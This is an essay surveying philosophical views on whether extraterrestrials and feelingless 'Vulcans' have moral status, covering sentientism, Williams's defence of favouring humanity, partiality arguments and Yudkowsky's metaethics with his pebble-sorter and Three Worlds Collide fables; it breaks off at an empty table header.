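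Chalmers adapts the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whom a runaway trolley kills, by putting an ordinary human on one track and five Vulcans on the other. He thinks it is clear that one should not kill the five to save the one. He also thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. He judges killing a Vulcan to be roughly as bad as killing a human and much worse than killing a chicken, even if nobody else is affected.

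Chalmers supports this judgment with an argument about people whose feelings are very faint. If they matter about as much as anyone else, it would be strange if a Vulcan, who feels only slightly less, didn't matter at all. If they matter only a little, then existing people with a narrow emotional range matter less than their more emotional neighbours, which he also finds monstrous. A defender of sentience can reply that having a capacity at all may give a being status, and that the difference between some and none can matter even when the amount is small. But the defender then has to explain why such a faint capacity should make so large a difference to a being's status.

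Other critics doubt that a Vulcan could have aims. Declan Smithies, who has written several replies to Chalmers, holds that wanting something involves a disposition to feel pleasure or satisfaction about it. On that theory, a Vulcan wants nothing, has no interests, and so lacks moral status. Chalmers notes that Kant made a similar point in his lectures on metaphysics, where he said that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know about objects "without being moved by them". If Kant was right about that, the unfeeling intelligence that follows the moral law without temptation might never do anything.

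Chalmers replies with evidence from neuroscience. Researchers argue that separate brain systems produce "wanting", the motivation to get something, and "liking", the pleasure of having it, and that each can occur without the other. People also do many dull things that bring them no pleasure. Both points are good evidence that a particular desire can occur without a feeling, but weaker evidence that a Vulcan is possible, because they come from animals that do feel, whose systems for wanting may have developed with the help of feeling.

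Smithies also borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who is simply disposed to turn on every radio he sees. Radioman likes neither music nor news, so he seems to have no reason to turn the radios on. Smithies thinks that the aims of a being without feelings would give it no better reason to act than Radioman has. Chalmers answers that Vulcans judge their aims to be important and act on that judgment. This distinguishes them from Radioman, but it leaves open what would make their judgments true.

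Luke Roelofs, in "Sentientism, Motivation, and Philosophical Vulcans" (2023), revises the sentience view to fit these cases. Under *motivational sentientism*, a being has moral status if it has conscious experiences that present it with reasons to act. Pain does this, and so might a Vulcan's conscious conviction that its research is worth doing. The revision keeps what seems important about suffering, that what happens matters to the sufferer, and excludes beings to which nothing matters.

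Chalmers finds Roelofs's proposal much more tenable than requiring pleasure or pain, but he worries that it still leaves some beings out. He imagines a "pure thinker" that consciously contemplates mathematics without senses, feelings or any motivation to act, and he thinks killing one would be seriously wrong. Roelofs could reply that a mind which keeps working on a proof must in some sense want to finish it. If its thoughts simply occur, without even that desire, the intuition that it would be wrong to stop them is much weaker. The intuition is weaker still for Smithies's example of a blob on the sea floor that has only occasional experiences of brightness, and Chalmers is unsure whether the blob has any moral status. Roelofs's proposal therefore seems to fit the clearest judgments about which beings have moral status and which don't.

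Vulcans also limit how far pleasure can serve as a common goal. A Vulcan could learn from human testimony that humans try hard to avoid pain, but it has never had the experience that is supposed to show pain is *bad*. It might help humans avoid pain because it values being helpful, but the introspective argument would give it no reason of its own to do so.

### Status without consciousness

Chalmers also considers "zombies", which act much like humans but, unlike Vulcans, have no conscious experiences at all. His judgments about them are less firm. He would save one conscious human over five zombies. His intuitions are unclear when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, but in practice he would kill the chicken because he might be wrong about zombies. If there is one chance in a thousand that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, he thinks it reasonable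 to save a thousand zombies over one chicken.

Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics Without Sentience*, goes further and argues that consciousness is probably not especially important to ethics. He assumes materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical. People are sure that consciousness matters mainly because of how it seems to them in introspection. But it does not seem physical to most people, so if materialism is true, introspection misleads us about the nature of consciousness, and we should also trust it less about the value of consciousness. Materialism also makes it likely that consciousness has no sharp boundary. Many physical processes would resemble ours to some extent, and there might be no fact about which of them are conscious. It would be odd if whether something counts morally depended on where we chose to draw the line.

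This argument also threatens the third step of Sinhababu's case for hedonism, which relies on introspection. Sinhababu could reply that introspection may be wrong about what pleasure is made of but right that it is good, just as people knew that water relieved thirst before they knew its chemistry. The comparison helps only a little, since people could check water's effect on thirst by means other than introspection.

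Kammerer suggests that ethics might rest on desires instead. But desires also come in degrees and shade into mere tendencies, so they lack a clear boundary too. Leonard Dung has defended the importance of sentience against both of Kammerer's arguments, and Kammerer stands by them in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024). Levy likewise proposes in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious* (2020) that mental states without any felt quality can account for much of a being's moral standing. Delon argues in *Agential value* that things can be good or bad for a being that is not sentient.

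Lee (2022), in *Speciesism & Sentientism*, points to a difference between requiring consciousness for moral status and the prejudice of favouring one's own species. Ignoring non-humans is arbitrary because some of them clearly have interests, but no non-conscious being clearly has any. This difference holds for the beings we know, though it would be less obvious if a non-conscious civilization asked humans not to destroy its cities.

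### How people judge invented aliens

Much of this debate relies on philosophers' intuitions, and psychologists have studied whether other people share them. In a series of experiments reported in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) found that ordinary people use two independent cues to decide which beings deserve moral concern: *experience*, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and *agency*, which covers complex thought and a complex way of life. Sytsma and Machery suggest that this explains why one philosophical tradition starts from feeling and another from reason.

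Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, used an invented alien animal to test the role of intelligence, which is one part of agency. They asked 59 people in the United States to imagine that scientists on another planet had discovered creatures called trablans, which live in groups and eat plants. At random, 31 participants were told that trablans use tools, solve problems and memorise sequences, and 28 were told that they can do none of this. One of the scientists then proposes hunting trablans for food, although the expedition has enough to eat.

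Among those who read about clever trablans, 93.5 per cent voted against the hunt, compared with 60.7 per cent of those who read about dull ones. On a seven-point scale of moral standing, clever trablans averaged 5.17 and dull ones 3.73. Participants' diets made little difference. The effect also appeared in a follow-up study in which the scientists were short of food to varying degrees.

These results do not show that people value intelligence apart from feeling. The descriptions did not mention pain, and earlier work by Piazza and others had found that when people think an animal is clever, they also tend to think it can suffer. Some participants may have protected the clever trablans because they imagined them suffering more. Most participants spared the dull trablans.

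In further studies, Piazza and Loughnan compared trablans with pigs and with tapirs, which some people in Asia and South America eat. When 89 participants read the same description of a highly intelligent animal, they gave pigs an average moral standing of 49 out of 100, tapirs 78 and trablans 74. In a larger experiment with British pork-eaters, information about intelligence affected the moral standing of tapirs and trablans but not of pigs. A third study found that people expect others to become much more concerned about pigs after learning how clever they are, but that people's own concern stays low when they learn it themselves.

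The pig results support Singer's reason for using E.T. in the classroom, since people seem to judge more consistently when their own food is not at stake. They also suggest that humans may misjudge any species they one day find useful. But even unbiased judgments are evidence only of which features humans respond to. If human minds track both experience and agency, humans will feel that Vulcans matter whether or not they do. Throg psychologists might find that their own participants respond to neither feature. Intuitions can show which beliefs people would have to give up to accept a theory. To show that the theory is false, we would also need a reason to think that those intuitions are reliable about minds so unlike any that shaped them.

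### How to tell whether an alien feels

Even if feeling is what matters, someone who meets an extraterrestrial must work out whether it can feel. Singer points out that we recognise suffering in animals partly because they share our ancestry and have similar nervous systems. The octopus is a harder case because our last common ancestor was a worm-like creature that lived 600 million years ago, so we rely more on its behaviour. We share no known ancestry with extraterrestrials, so Singer would test their behaviour too. If there were reasonable grounds to think they may suffer, he would give their interests equal consideration, with a discount for uncertainty.

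Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, explain why behaviour might be good evidence without relying on any theory of consciousness. Their argument has these steps:

1. Call a being *behaviourally sophisticated* if it can pursue complex goals, communicate in complex ways and cooperate in complex ways. The definition covers only what it does, so it might or might not be conscious.
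2. Such beings have arisen, or will arise, independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe.
3. In astronomy, the Copernican principle is that we should not assume we occupy a special position. Similarly, we should not assume that we are special among behaviourally sophisticated beings in being conscious.
4. If only humans and a few others were conscious, we would be special in just this way, like someone who happened to live at the exact centre of the universe. We should therefore assume that we are not so rare.
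5. If some of these beings are conscious and others are not, some important difference should explain it.
6. Unless we find such a difference, we should by default treat any behaviourally sophisticated extraterrestrial as conscious.

The second step is modest, since a thousand cases would be only about one for every billion galaxies. A related draft by Pober and Schwitzgebel, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, cites a survey whose median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilization per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. The draft also shows that the argument needs its fifth step, because the Copernican principle alone does not imply that most sophisticated species are conscious. We would be strikingly lucky to be among the conscious species if only 2 per cent were conscious, but much less so if 20 per cent were.

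The default can also fail for particular beings. If an extraterrestrial turned out to be solid wood inside, we would have reason to doubt that it was conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober make another exception for *consciousness mimics*, whose makers or ancestors copied the outward signs of consciousness for their effect on an audience. They count present language models as mimics, because training selects outputs that resemble human text. They conclude that conversation with a mimic is poor evidence of consciousness, which leaves open whether the mimic is conscious. They would not expect an alien probe to be a mimic, since its builders would more likely have designed it to explore than to impress an audience.

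The third premise is the weakest. Only a conscious being can notice that it is conscious and wonder how rare that is. If one species in a thousand were conscious, its members would still find themselves conscious every time they checked. Similarly, guests at a dinner for lottery winners should not conclude that most tickets win. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that "observers" can include any behaviourally sophisticated being, conscious or not. That makes the comparison possible, but it does not explain why we should reason as if we might have been unconscious observers.

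The argument still has some force without the third step. The fifth step does not depend on luck, and it means that anyone who denies that an alien is conscious must say what the alien lacks. "It is not made of our kind of cells" is a poor answer without some reason to think that such cells are essential to consciousness. Consciousness might still depend on some hidden feature of Earth's biology, but we would need evidence to believe that.

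The argument concludes that extraterrestrials are probably conscious, but for utilitarian ethics it also matters whether they feel pleasure and pain, and a Vulcan is conscious without feeling either. One could apply the same reasoning to pleasure and pain, since it would be equally odd if humans were almost the only sophisticated beings that felt them. Evolution gives some support, because Chalmers thinks these feelings are among the oldest kinds of consciousness on Earth, so nearly any conscious animal has them. An evolved alien that avoids injury and seeks food has probably faced similar pressures. An alien that has redesigned its own mind, however, might have removed pain and perhaps pleasure too.

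### What would settle whether feeling is necessary

Almost everyone in this debate, including Chalmers, agrees that a being that can suffer has moral status. Whether a being *must* be able to feel pleasure or pain to have moral status depends on open questions. Only one of them, whether a creature can form or keep an aim without some capacity for feeling, is partly scientific. If neuroscientists found that none can, Vulcans with projects could not exist, and the sentience view would lose its most troublesome counterexample. Finding a Vulcan would show that such minds are possible, but we would still have to decide what we owed it.

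That decision depends partly on whether a life can go well or badly for someone who feels nothing good or bad. Many philosophers think a deceived person can be worse off than an undeceived one even if both have exactly the same experiences. If so, welfare involves more than feeling. But a being without feelings might still have no welfare, because truth and achievement might be good only for someone who can also enjoy things. An argument that truth and achievement are good for a Vulcan in their own right would strongly support the view that feeling is unnecessary.

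The Vulcan might have moral status even without welfare. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen distinguishes concern for how well a being's life goes from respect for its authority to run that life, even imprudently. He asks whether there could be beings that we should respect even though nothing is good or bad for them. A sound version of Korsgaard's or Gewirth's argument would show that such beings are possible.

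Singer's discount for uncertainty can apply to doubts about ethics as well as doubts about what an alien feels. For example, a traveller who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a Vulcan matters as much as a human should not kill it to save an hour.

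## The view that humans may favour humanity

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams defends the common habit of caring more about human beings than about other creatures. Sidgwick had asked people to judge from the point of view of the universe, but Williams denied that the universe has a point of view. He does not claim that humans are better than everything else, so finding a better species would not refute him.

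### Importance to us

Renaissance thinkers mostly assumed that humans had a definite importance in the scheme of things, either as the finest of God's creatures or as sinners whose fate concerned him. Many people now believe that humans matter very little because the universe is so vast. Williams thinks both views make the mistake of assuming a cosmic point of view from which human importance can be judged. If there is none, humans are neither important nor unimportant to the universe, and their lives can matter only from a point of view that somebody has, such as the human one.

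Guy Kahane disputes this in "Our Cosmic Insignificance" (2014). He argues that it makes sense to ask how much of the universe's value lies in human lives, and that a great deal of it may if there is no other intelligent life. To reject this argument, Williams has to deny that lives have value independently of anyone valuing them, and moral realists will not accept that denial.

Williams next considers how the thought "it's a human being" works in practice. When we hear that a fire has trapped some human beings, we send as much help as we can without asking how clever they are. We could try to justify this by pointing to language and culture, which no other animal has to the same degree. But then we would have to explain why these matter more than the variety of insects, for example. Williams thinks we could answer only that it is simply better for language and culture to flourish, which brings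 back the cosmic point of view.

Singer thinks killing a human is especially serious because most humans are persons, aware of themselves as existing over time. Williams asks why self-awareness should count when being human does not. If it counts because we value it, then being human should count too, because we also value human beings. If it counts because it is better in itself, we again need a cosmic point of view. His argument puts the preference for persons and the preference for humans on an equal footing, but someone who values both cannot use it to decide which to save.

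Williams does not rank animals as low as Kant did. He points out that "humane" describes sympathy for animals as well as for people, and he thinks opponents of speciesism are often right about particular policies. He rejects only the idea that concern for animals needs approval from outside human life. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams while finding the case against factory farming "utterly convincing". Grau also accepts that an animal could sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's.

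### An observer who felt everything

Utilitarians sometimes explain impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows of every creature's suffering and takes it all on equally. Williams doubts that they have ever imagined being this observer. Feeling all the suffering on Earth, even for a few seconds, would be unbearable, he argues, and anyone who acted on that feeling would destroy the planet if they could. He concludes that we have to care unequally to stay sane, and that we shouldn't treat this as a defect to correct.

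Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, both of whom Grau quotes, reply that Williams has described a *negative utilitarian*, who cares only about reducing suffering. They say an observer who also took on every pleasure might well want life to continue. Grau answers that pleasure would be little comfort to anyone in such torment. He draws a comparison with a scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would torture one small child to death to make everyone happy, and Alyosha says no.

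Grau may be right about how a human would react, but a person could break down under all that pain without judging that the bad in the world outweighs the good. Surgeons probably make better decisions because they don't feel every cut. An extraterrestrial with a steadier mind might take in all the suffering on Earth and still conclude that life there should go on. A better objection, from Williams, is that nobody has explained why such a mind's verdict should govern human lives.

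### Visitors who know better

Williams ends his essay with imaginary visitors who are intelligent, live by rules and can argue with us. He says that the only moral question about animals is how we should treat them, and that anyone who thought the same about these visitors would be seriously underestimating the problem.

Some cases are easy, such as extraterrestrial visitors who intend to eat us. We would defend ourselves, and Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights.

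Williams imagines other visitors who are kind but horrible to look at, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and who want to live closely with us. Some philosophers would say that their kindness matters morally but their looks do not. Williams then supposes that they also want, peacefully, to make the world more disgusting by our standards. Even if we shared all our moral principles with them, those principles might not tell us how to live together, and the best arrangement might be to make a non-aggression pact and keep well apart.

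It is harder to know what to do about visitors who are fairly good-looking, benevolent and reasonable, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators, including the utilitarians, and resisters, who would organise under a slogan such as "Stand up for human beings". He thinks this slogan is a genuine moral appeal to species loyalty, and that we already rely on the same loyalty whenever we help someone just because they are human. We seldom need to state it, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

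In the last case, wise and fair-minded visitors conclude that human prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve unless they remove us. Williams does not claim that such visitors would have to think this, or that humans who believe in universal principles would have to agree. But if those humans hesitated, they could not rule out that their reluctance was just another self-serving prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left at that point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

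Williams uses the question to show where he thinks justification stops. Anyone who wants humanity to prove its worth to an impartial judge has to accept the judge's decision, even if that decision is extinction. A person who finds this absurd has discovered that their loyalty to human beings never depended on the judge's approval.

Singer would accept a fair and well-informed judge's verdict that there was no alternative to removing us, though he thinks such a verdict far-fetched. He would reject the tribal instinct and answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Savulescu suggests that people could resist out of self-interest. Grau thinks this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether believers in universal principles could resist on *moral* grounds.

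Some universal principles could condemn the visitors' plan. A Kantian could tell the visitors that it is wrong to kill rational beings to improve conditions for others, and would defend the visitors in the same way if humans planned to remove them. The case is therefore a problem for theories that would sacrifice anyone for a better overall outcome, but not for universal principles in general. Loyalty to humanity makes more of a difference when nobody threatens anyone's rights. If the visitors merely asked us to have no more children and leave them the planet, we would have a right to refuse, and loyalty would give us a reason to do so.

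### The comparison with racism

Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas* credits the animal advocate Richard Ryder with the word "speciesism" and quotes Singer's definition of it as a prejudice or bias in favour of one's own species and against the interests of others. Critics of favouring humans compare it to racism, asking why "he's one of us" should justify favouring a human when it does not justify giving a job to a white applicant.

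Williams replies that the two attitudes work differently. Racists who had to defend themselves seldom relied on race alone, but made false claims about intelligence or character that would have been relevant if true. People openly give "it's a human being" as a reason and feel no need to add anything. Savulescu objects that this difference is an accident of history, since a racist could drop the false claims and treat race as a basic reason too. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), also suggest that humans have never had to say more because, as far as we know, the only beings who can understand the claim are those who benefit from it.

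Grau answers that Williams was describing how people think, and that a fact about us can be deep even if it could have been different. He adds that Williams never said this difference proves that favouring humans is not a prejudice. Grau reads the essay correctly, but his reading does not answer the objection, because a racist who gave up his bad arguments and simply said "one of us" would be no better justified.

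Williams also replies that favouring humans over animals differs from racism. A white man who thinks the only question about people of other races is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, he argues, because they can speak for themselves. With animals, how we should treat them is the only question. This difference is real, but it would not apply to extraterrestrials who could speak for themselves, so it cannot justify favouring humans over them.

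### Whether species membership is arbitrary

Savulescu repeatedly objects that species membership is arbitrary, because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We would probably not mind much, so he concludes that species is not what we care about. Grau answers that "human being" is an everyday concept, much older than genetics, and that our silicon neighbours would fall under it.

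Savulescu also argues that our practices show that we value persons, not humans as such. For example, doctors sometimes disconnect the feeding tubes of patients in a persistent vegetative state. Grau answers with an example that the philosopher Cora Diamond discussed in "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978). We do not eat our dead, even though a corpse cannot think or suffer. Grau also cites Elizabeth Anderson's observation that we think a child has a right to learn a language but a chimpanzee, however clever, does not.

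These practices suggest that people respond to humanity itself, but they do not settle whether people should. McMahan, who thinks our treatment of a being should depend on its own characteristics, asks whether the practices count against his view or the view gives us reason to doubt them. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that some critics have misunderstood Williams's essay, and she connects it with his criticisms of moral theory. Critics who demand a principle that explains why humanity counts are asking for the kind of theory Williams thought ethics did not need.

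### Whether the view depends on a theory of reasons

Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could lead her to do it. Savulescu objects that, on this theory, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. He thinks reasons come from facts such as the badness of pain, regardless of what anyone wants.

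Grau replies that Williams counted loyalties, projects and emotional habits among a person's motives, and thought that deliberation and imagination could change them. An indifferent parent may therefore still have a reason to care. Grau adds that if some reasons exist independently of our motives, a reason to care about humanity could be one of them. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) also answers Savulescu, and argues that there is nothing obviously wrong with being a speciesist.

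Grau's last point seems right, so one can defend loyalty to humanity without accepting Williams's theory of reasons. The theory matters more to what we can say about extraterrestrials. If nothing in a Throg's motives could lead it to care about humans, the theory implies that it has no reason to spare them.

### Loyalty modelled on family and country

Savulescu rejects Williams's argument, but he and two colleagues have tried to give loyalty to humanity a better foundation. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) start with cases in which most people accept partiality. You may save your drowning brother rather than two drowning strangers, but you may not save one man rather than two others because he belongs to your race. They explain the difference by arguing that an attachment justifies partiality only if it is valuable in itself.

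Because most humans have never met, Pugh and colleagues compare humanity to a nation rather than to a group of siblings. Their *Bio-Conservatism* article uses the philosopher Thomas Hurka's account of national loyalty, in which partiality depends on a shared history and on the good that people have produced through it. This account would not justify a former SS soldier's partiality towards his comrades, because their shared history is evil, or your partiality towards a perfect clone of your wife, who would have all her good qualities but no history with you. Citizens who have created a national health service do have a shared history that has done some good, even though most of them are strangers. Pugh and colleagues think the same is true of humans. Only humans share the history in which their species developed the capacities that make them persons, and they have produced science, art and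 a great deal of welfare.

A long common history and admirable achievements do not separate humanity from race as clearly as Pugh and colleagues hope, because people of one race may also have them. Pugh and colleagues could answer that the best human achievements came from many peoples working together, but humans and extraterrestrials might work together too. Pugh and colleagues admit that John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, two of the philosophers whose accounts of partiality they draw on, doubt that partiality can extend to humanity. If it cannot, they say, their view may just be speciesism.

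### What the loyalty permits

Suppose a building is on fire, with a permanently unconscious human in one room and a benevolent extraterrestrial person in another. Pugh and colleagues think you must save the extraterrestrial. If the human is a person too, they think it plausible that you may save the human, because the two then have equally strong claims and loyalty to humanity can break the tie.

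They also think we might be permitted to save humanity instead of an alien civilization of greater value, "at least up to a point". A tie-breaker cannot justify that choice, because the two civilizations are not equal in value. The permission would have to resemble the one that lets you save your brother instead of two strangers. They do not say how much better or larger the alien civilization must be before saving humanity becomes impermissible.

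Loyalty could also justify refusing to make way for superior successors. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen held that we have some reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. He would not want to eliminate all our bad features, perhaps including envy, because they help make humans the creatures we cherish and because "they are us". Pugh and colleagues similarly think we may refuse to transform ourselves radically, or to let "post-humans" replace us, even if the change would be an improvement from an impartial point of view. They argue that refusing harms no one, because beings who never exist cannot suffer from it.

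Stronger reasons can still outweigh loyalty to humanity. If people had to change human moral character to stop a small group from destroying everyone, saving those lives would matter more than keeping human nature as it is. Loyalty also gives little reason to oppose longer lives, since ageing takes away many capacities people want to keep.

Harming others to benefit your own group is much harder to justify than helping your group first. You may save your brother before a stranger, but you may not kill the stranger to get your brother a kidney. McMahan holds that partiality to one's own species could at most justify doing slightly more for its members, and would not reduce the respect we owe other persons. Pugh and colleagues likewise put duties to non-human persons first, so on their view human settlers may not clear an inhabited planet to make room for themselves. Williams does not draw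 this limit explicitly, though he acknowledges the lies and violence that often accompany group loyalty.

If humans may favour humanity, then members of other species, such as Throgs, may favour their own. Each side can understand the other's reason without having any reason to help. Such loyalty therefore gives humans and Throgs no common goal, although both could accept a rule against harming others to benefit their own kind.

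### An augmented descendant and an adopted alien

Suppose parents edit their children's genes a little in every generation. After a thousand years, a woman named Mara is born who could not have had children with anyone alive today. She lives for centuries and thinks too fast for us to follow, but she reads Homer and keeps her great-grandmother's letters. She is not human by the test of interbreeding, but she might be by Grau's everyday concept, if people who knew her would think of her as one of their own kind.

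Pugh and colleagues answer more clearly by comparing the history of a species to the life of a person. Overlapping memories and desires connect an old man to the boy he was, even if he remembers nothing of his childhood. Gradual change could preserve humanity's shared history in the same way, so we could be partial to Mara. If a laboratory made an exact copy of her next year, in a single step, we would have less reason to favour the copy, because such a sudden change would break that history. We already treat identical minds differently when we prefer a wife to her clone, although doing so seems odd.

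A bigger problem is that gradual change can lead anywhere. Mara's descendants might slowly lose all interest in music, friendship and one another, even though each generation was closely connected to the one before. Continuity would still give us a reason to favour them, and we might not want one. Hurka's other condition could end the partiality, because their history would no longer be producing much good, but then loyalty would depend on what the descendants value as well as where they came from.

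Suppose that a family in Lisbon adopts an extraterrestrial infant, Tomé, who grows up speaking Portuguese and trains as a nurse. Pugh and colleagues base partiality on a shared biological history as well as a cultural one, which seems to exclude Tomé because he has no human ancestors. But they also compare humanity to a nation, and immigrants can become full members of a country without sharing its people's ancestry, which suggests that Tomé could belong too. Pugh and colleagues exclude domesticated animals, which have long been part of human culture, because these animals had no part in the history that made humans persons. Tomé had no part in that history either, but neither did human babies born in the same year, and he learns from it as they do.

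If shared history is what matters, Tomé has a better claim to our partiality than a human child whom the Throgs have raised on their own planet. If the benevolent visitors came to remodel humanity and Tomé joined the resisters, he could answer Williams's question of which side he is on as easily as they could, and they would have little reason to reject him because of his chromosomes.

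## The view that "good" refers to what human values pick out

In Williams's view, no higher authority can decide between the visitors and the resisters. Yudkowsky also rejects such an authority, but he thinks moral claims can still be plainly true or false. On his account, "good" refers to what human values pick out on full reflection. The child-eating aliens therefore hold no false belief about what is good, and "good" is a poor translation of their word for what they pursue.

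### Why no argument persuades every mind

Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) asks whether any moral argument could convince every possible mind. Even if we consider only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits, there are about two to the power of a trillion of them, and a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. Yudkowsky adds an argument from physics:

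1. A mind is a physical system, and its agreement with an argument is a physical event, such as a transistor putting out +3 volts.
2. Someone could build an almost identical system in which the transistor puts out −3 volts at that moment. Yudkowsky pictures a little grey man who climbs through a trapdoor and flips it.
3. To persuade this second mind as well, the argument would have to overrule the mind's own workings from outside.
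4. Nothing can do that, so for any argument there is a possible mind that rejects it.

He concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds". The same goes for reasoning about evidence. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A common rule of probability gives a 5/7 chance that the next ball will be red. A mind with odd enough starting assumptions could arrive at 2/7 while still obeying the laws of probability. We don't usually conclude from this that science is a matter of taste, so the existence of minds that reject our moral arguments does not show that morality is a matter of taste either.

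A Kantian can accept all of this. Korsgaard claims that rational agents who fail to value humanity are making a mistake, but she need not claim that they will all admit it. The mind with the grey man inside may be irrational. To answer her, Yudkowsky needs to show that a mind could reject our values without making a mistake.

### The pebble-sorters

He describes such minds in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a fable he published in August 2008. Its characters care only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They think the only justified reason to eat or mate is to sort more pebbles. Three thousand years ago a leader named Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and centuries passed before educated opinion turned against him. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

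The fable leaves readers to notice that the correct heaps contain prime numbers of pebbles. Heaps of 91 and 1,957 are incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103. The pebble-sorters have never stated this rule and rely on intuition, which works for small heaps but fails for large ones.

A few cynics, the Heap Relativists, say that opinion about heaps has merely drifted and that nothing makes 91 incorrect. They are wrong, because 91 has the same factors whatever anyone thinks of it. Most of their opponents, who plan to build an artificial superintelligence, are also wrong to expect it to make correct heaps without instruction. They think no mind that clever could consider 8 correct. A superintelligence would know that 8 is not prime, but knowing this would give it no reason to pile up pebbles.

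Yudkowsky accepts the comparison defenders of discovery make with arithmetic, but draws the opposite conclusion. Humans know far more about primes than the pebble-sorters do, yet feel no duty to build prime-numbered heaps. Similarly, a pebble-sorter could learn exactly which acts humans call kind, and predict our verdict on new cases, without feeling any duty to be kind.

On Yudkowsky's view, "good" names a standard like primality but far more complicated. People apply it by intuition and can be wrong about it, as Biko was about 91. The standard also stays fixed when desires change. Just as 91 would not become prime if a drug made every pebble-sorter love heaps of 91, cruelty would still be bad if a drug made every human enjoy it, because "bad" refers to the values that humans have now.

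This makes the view hard to classify. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai points out that Yudkowsky speaks of moral facts about what every intelligence should value, while holding that only humans are likely to discover these facts and be moved by them. Dai finds this usage counterintuitive. He reserves "moral facts" for facts that most intelligent beings could discover and find at least somewhat motivating, so he places Yudkowsky among those who deny that there are facts about what everyone should value. Yudkowsky talks like a realist, but many anti-realists could accept his explanation of moral language.

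Differences between humans are a bigger problem for this view. If two people would still disagree after endless reflection, "good" might refer to a different standard for each of them, as it does for humans and pebble-sorters. This view works only if human values, after reflection, are similar enough for "good" to have one meaning among us.

### Why the view is not selfish

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky imagines a critic who calls this view provincial. The critic can picture a galaxy full of agents quite unlike humans who find great value in their own goals, and is happy to let them have the future. Yudkowsky answers that he would welcome such a galaxy too, including beings whose pleasures he could not share. But he argues that most possible minds would not create one, because the wish to see many kinds of mind flourish is itself a human value. A *paperclip maximizer*, his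 standard example of an artificial mind with alien goals, would turn the galaxy into paperclips and would not miss the variety.

The critic has confused who holds a value with what the value is about. A father's concern for his daughter is a state of his brain, but what he wants is for her life to go well. Humans can likewise value the welfare and freedom of extraterrestrials. Those values could give us good reason not to torment a being that makes paperclips, without giving us any reason to want more paperclips.

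Yudkowsky thinks a small change in values can destroy nearly everything worthwhile. He imagines a mind that has every human value except boredom, and so replays one superb experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that go with discovery and friendship but does not care whether the discoveries and friendships are real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He is not sure this third mind is possible.

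Yudkowsky argues that a mind can succeed without disliking repetition, even though the dislike was useful enough for humans to evolve it. An efficient mind needs to explore only until it has found a good option. Most minds would then do best, by their own standards, to repeat it. Humans seek novelty for its own sake because of how their ancestors happened to evolve.

These cases support Yudkowsky's claim that losing *some* single values would be disastrous. They are weaker evidence about evolved aliens, because he stipulates that one value is missing and does not show that evolution on another planet would fail to produce that value.

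The view also raises a moral worry, because it makes the protection of aliens depend on human concern. If people would not care about extraterrestrials even after full reflection, the view implies that tormenting them would not be bad. Kantians and utilitarians would say it was wrong anyway. Yudkowsky can say that people who don't care about aliens today are mistaken if reflection would change their minds, but he has no further standard for criticising what they would value after reflection.

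### Three species and one compromise

*Three Worlds Collide* illustrates these ideas. After meeting the child-eating aliens, whom they call Babyeaters, the human crew receives a long and carefully composed message from them urging humans to eat their own children. The Babyeaters claim to rely on universal principles. They argue that a species evolves faster and survives longer if it breeds hundreds of young and eats nearly all of them, and that every species has an interest in survival.

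Nobody on the human ship is convinced. An officer asks whether the Babyeaters have ever bred thousands of young instead of hundreds, which would speed up evolution even more. They easily could, but they never have. They were eating their children millions of years before they heard of evolution, so the argument is a rationalisation. The human captain, Akon, had considered sending a similar message to the Babyeaters but decided against it. The science-fiction writer Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, remarks on how much trouble the crew has saying why the practice is wrong.

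Successfully persuading the aliens might be worse. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the ship's psychologist warns that they have no concept of forgiveness. If they came to believe they had committed such a great wrong, they would hunt down and kill one another until none were left. Altering their genes so that they had only one child at a time would leave them hating themselves.

Then a third species, the Superhappies, arrives. They are far more advanced than the other two, take pleasure in nearly everything, and feel one another's emotions through something like sex. They view human parents who let their children feel pain in much the same way that the humans view the Babyeaters. They propose that all three species change their values to reach a compromise.

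| Species | What it values | What it would have to accept | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
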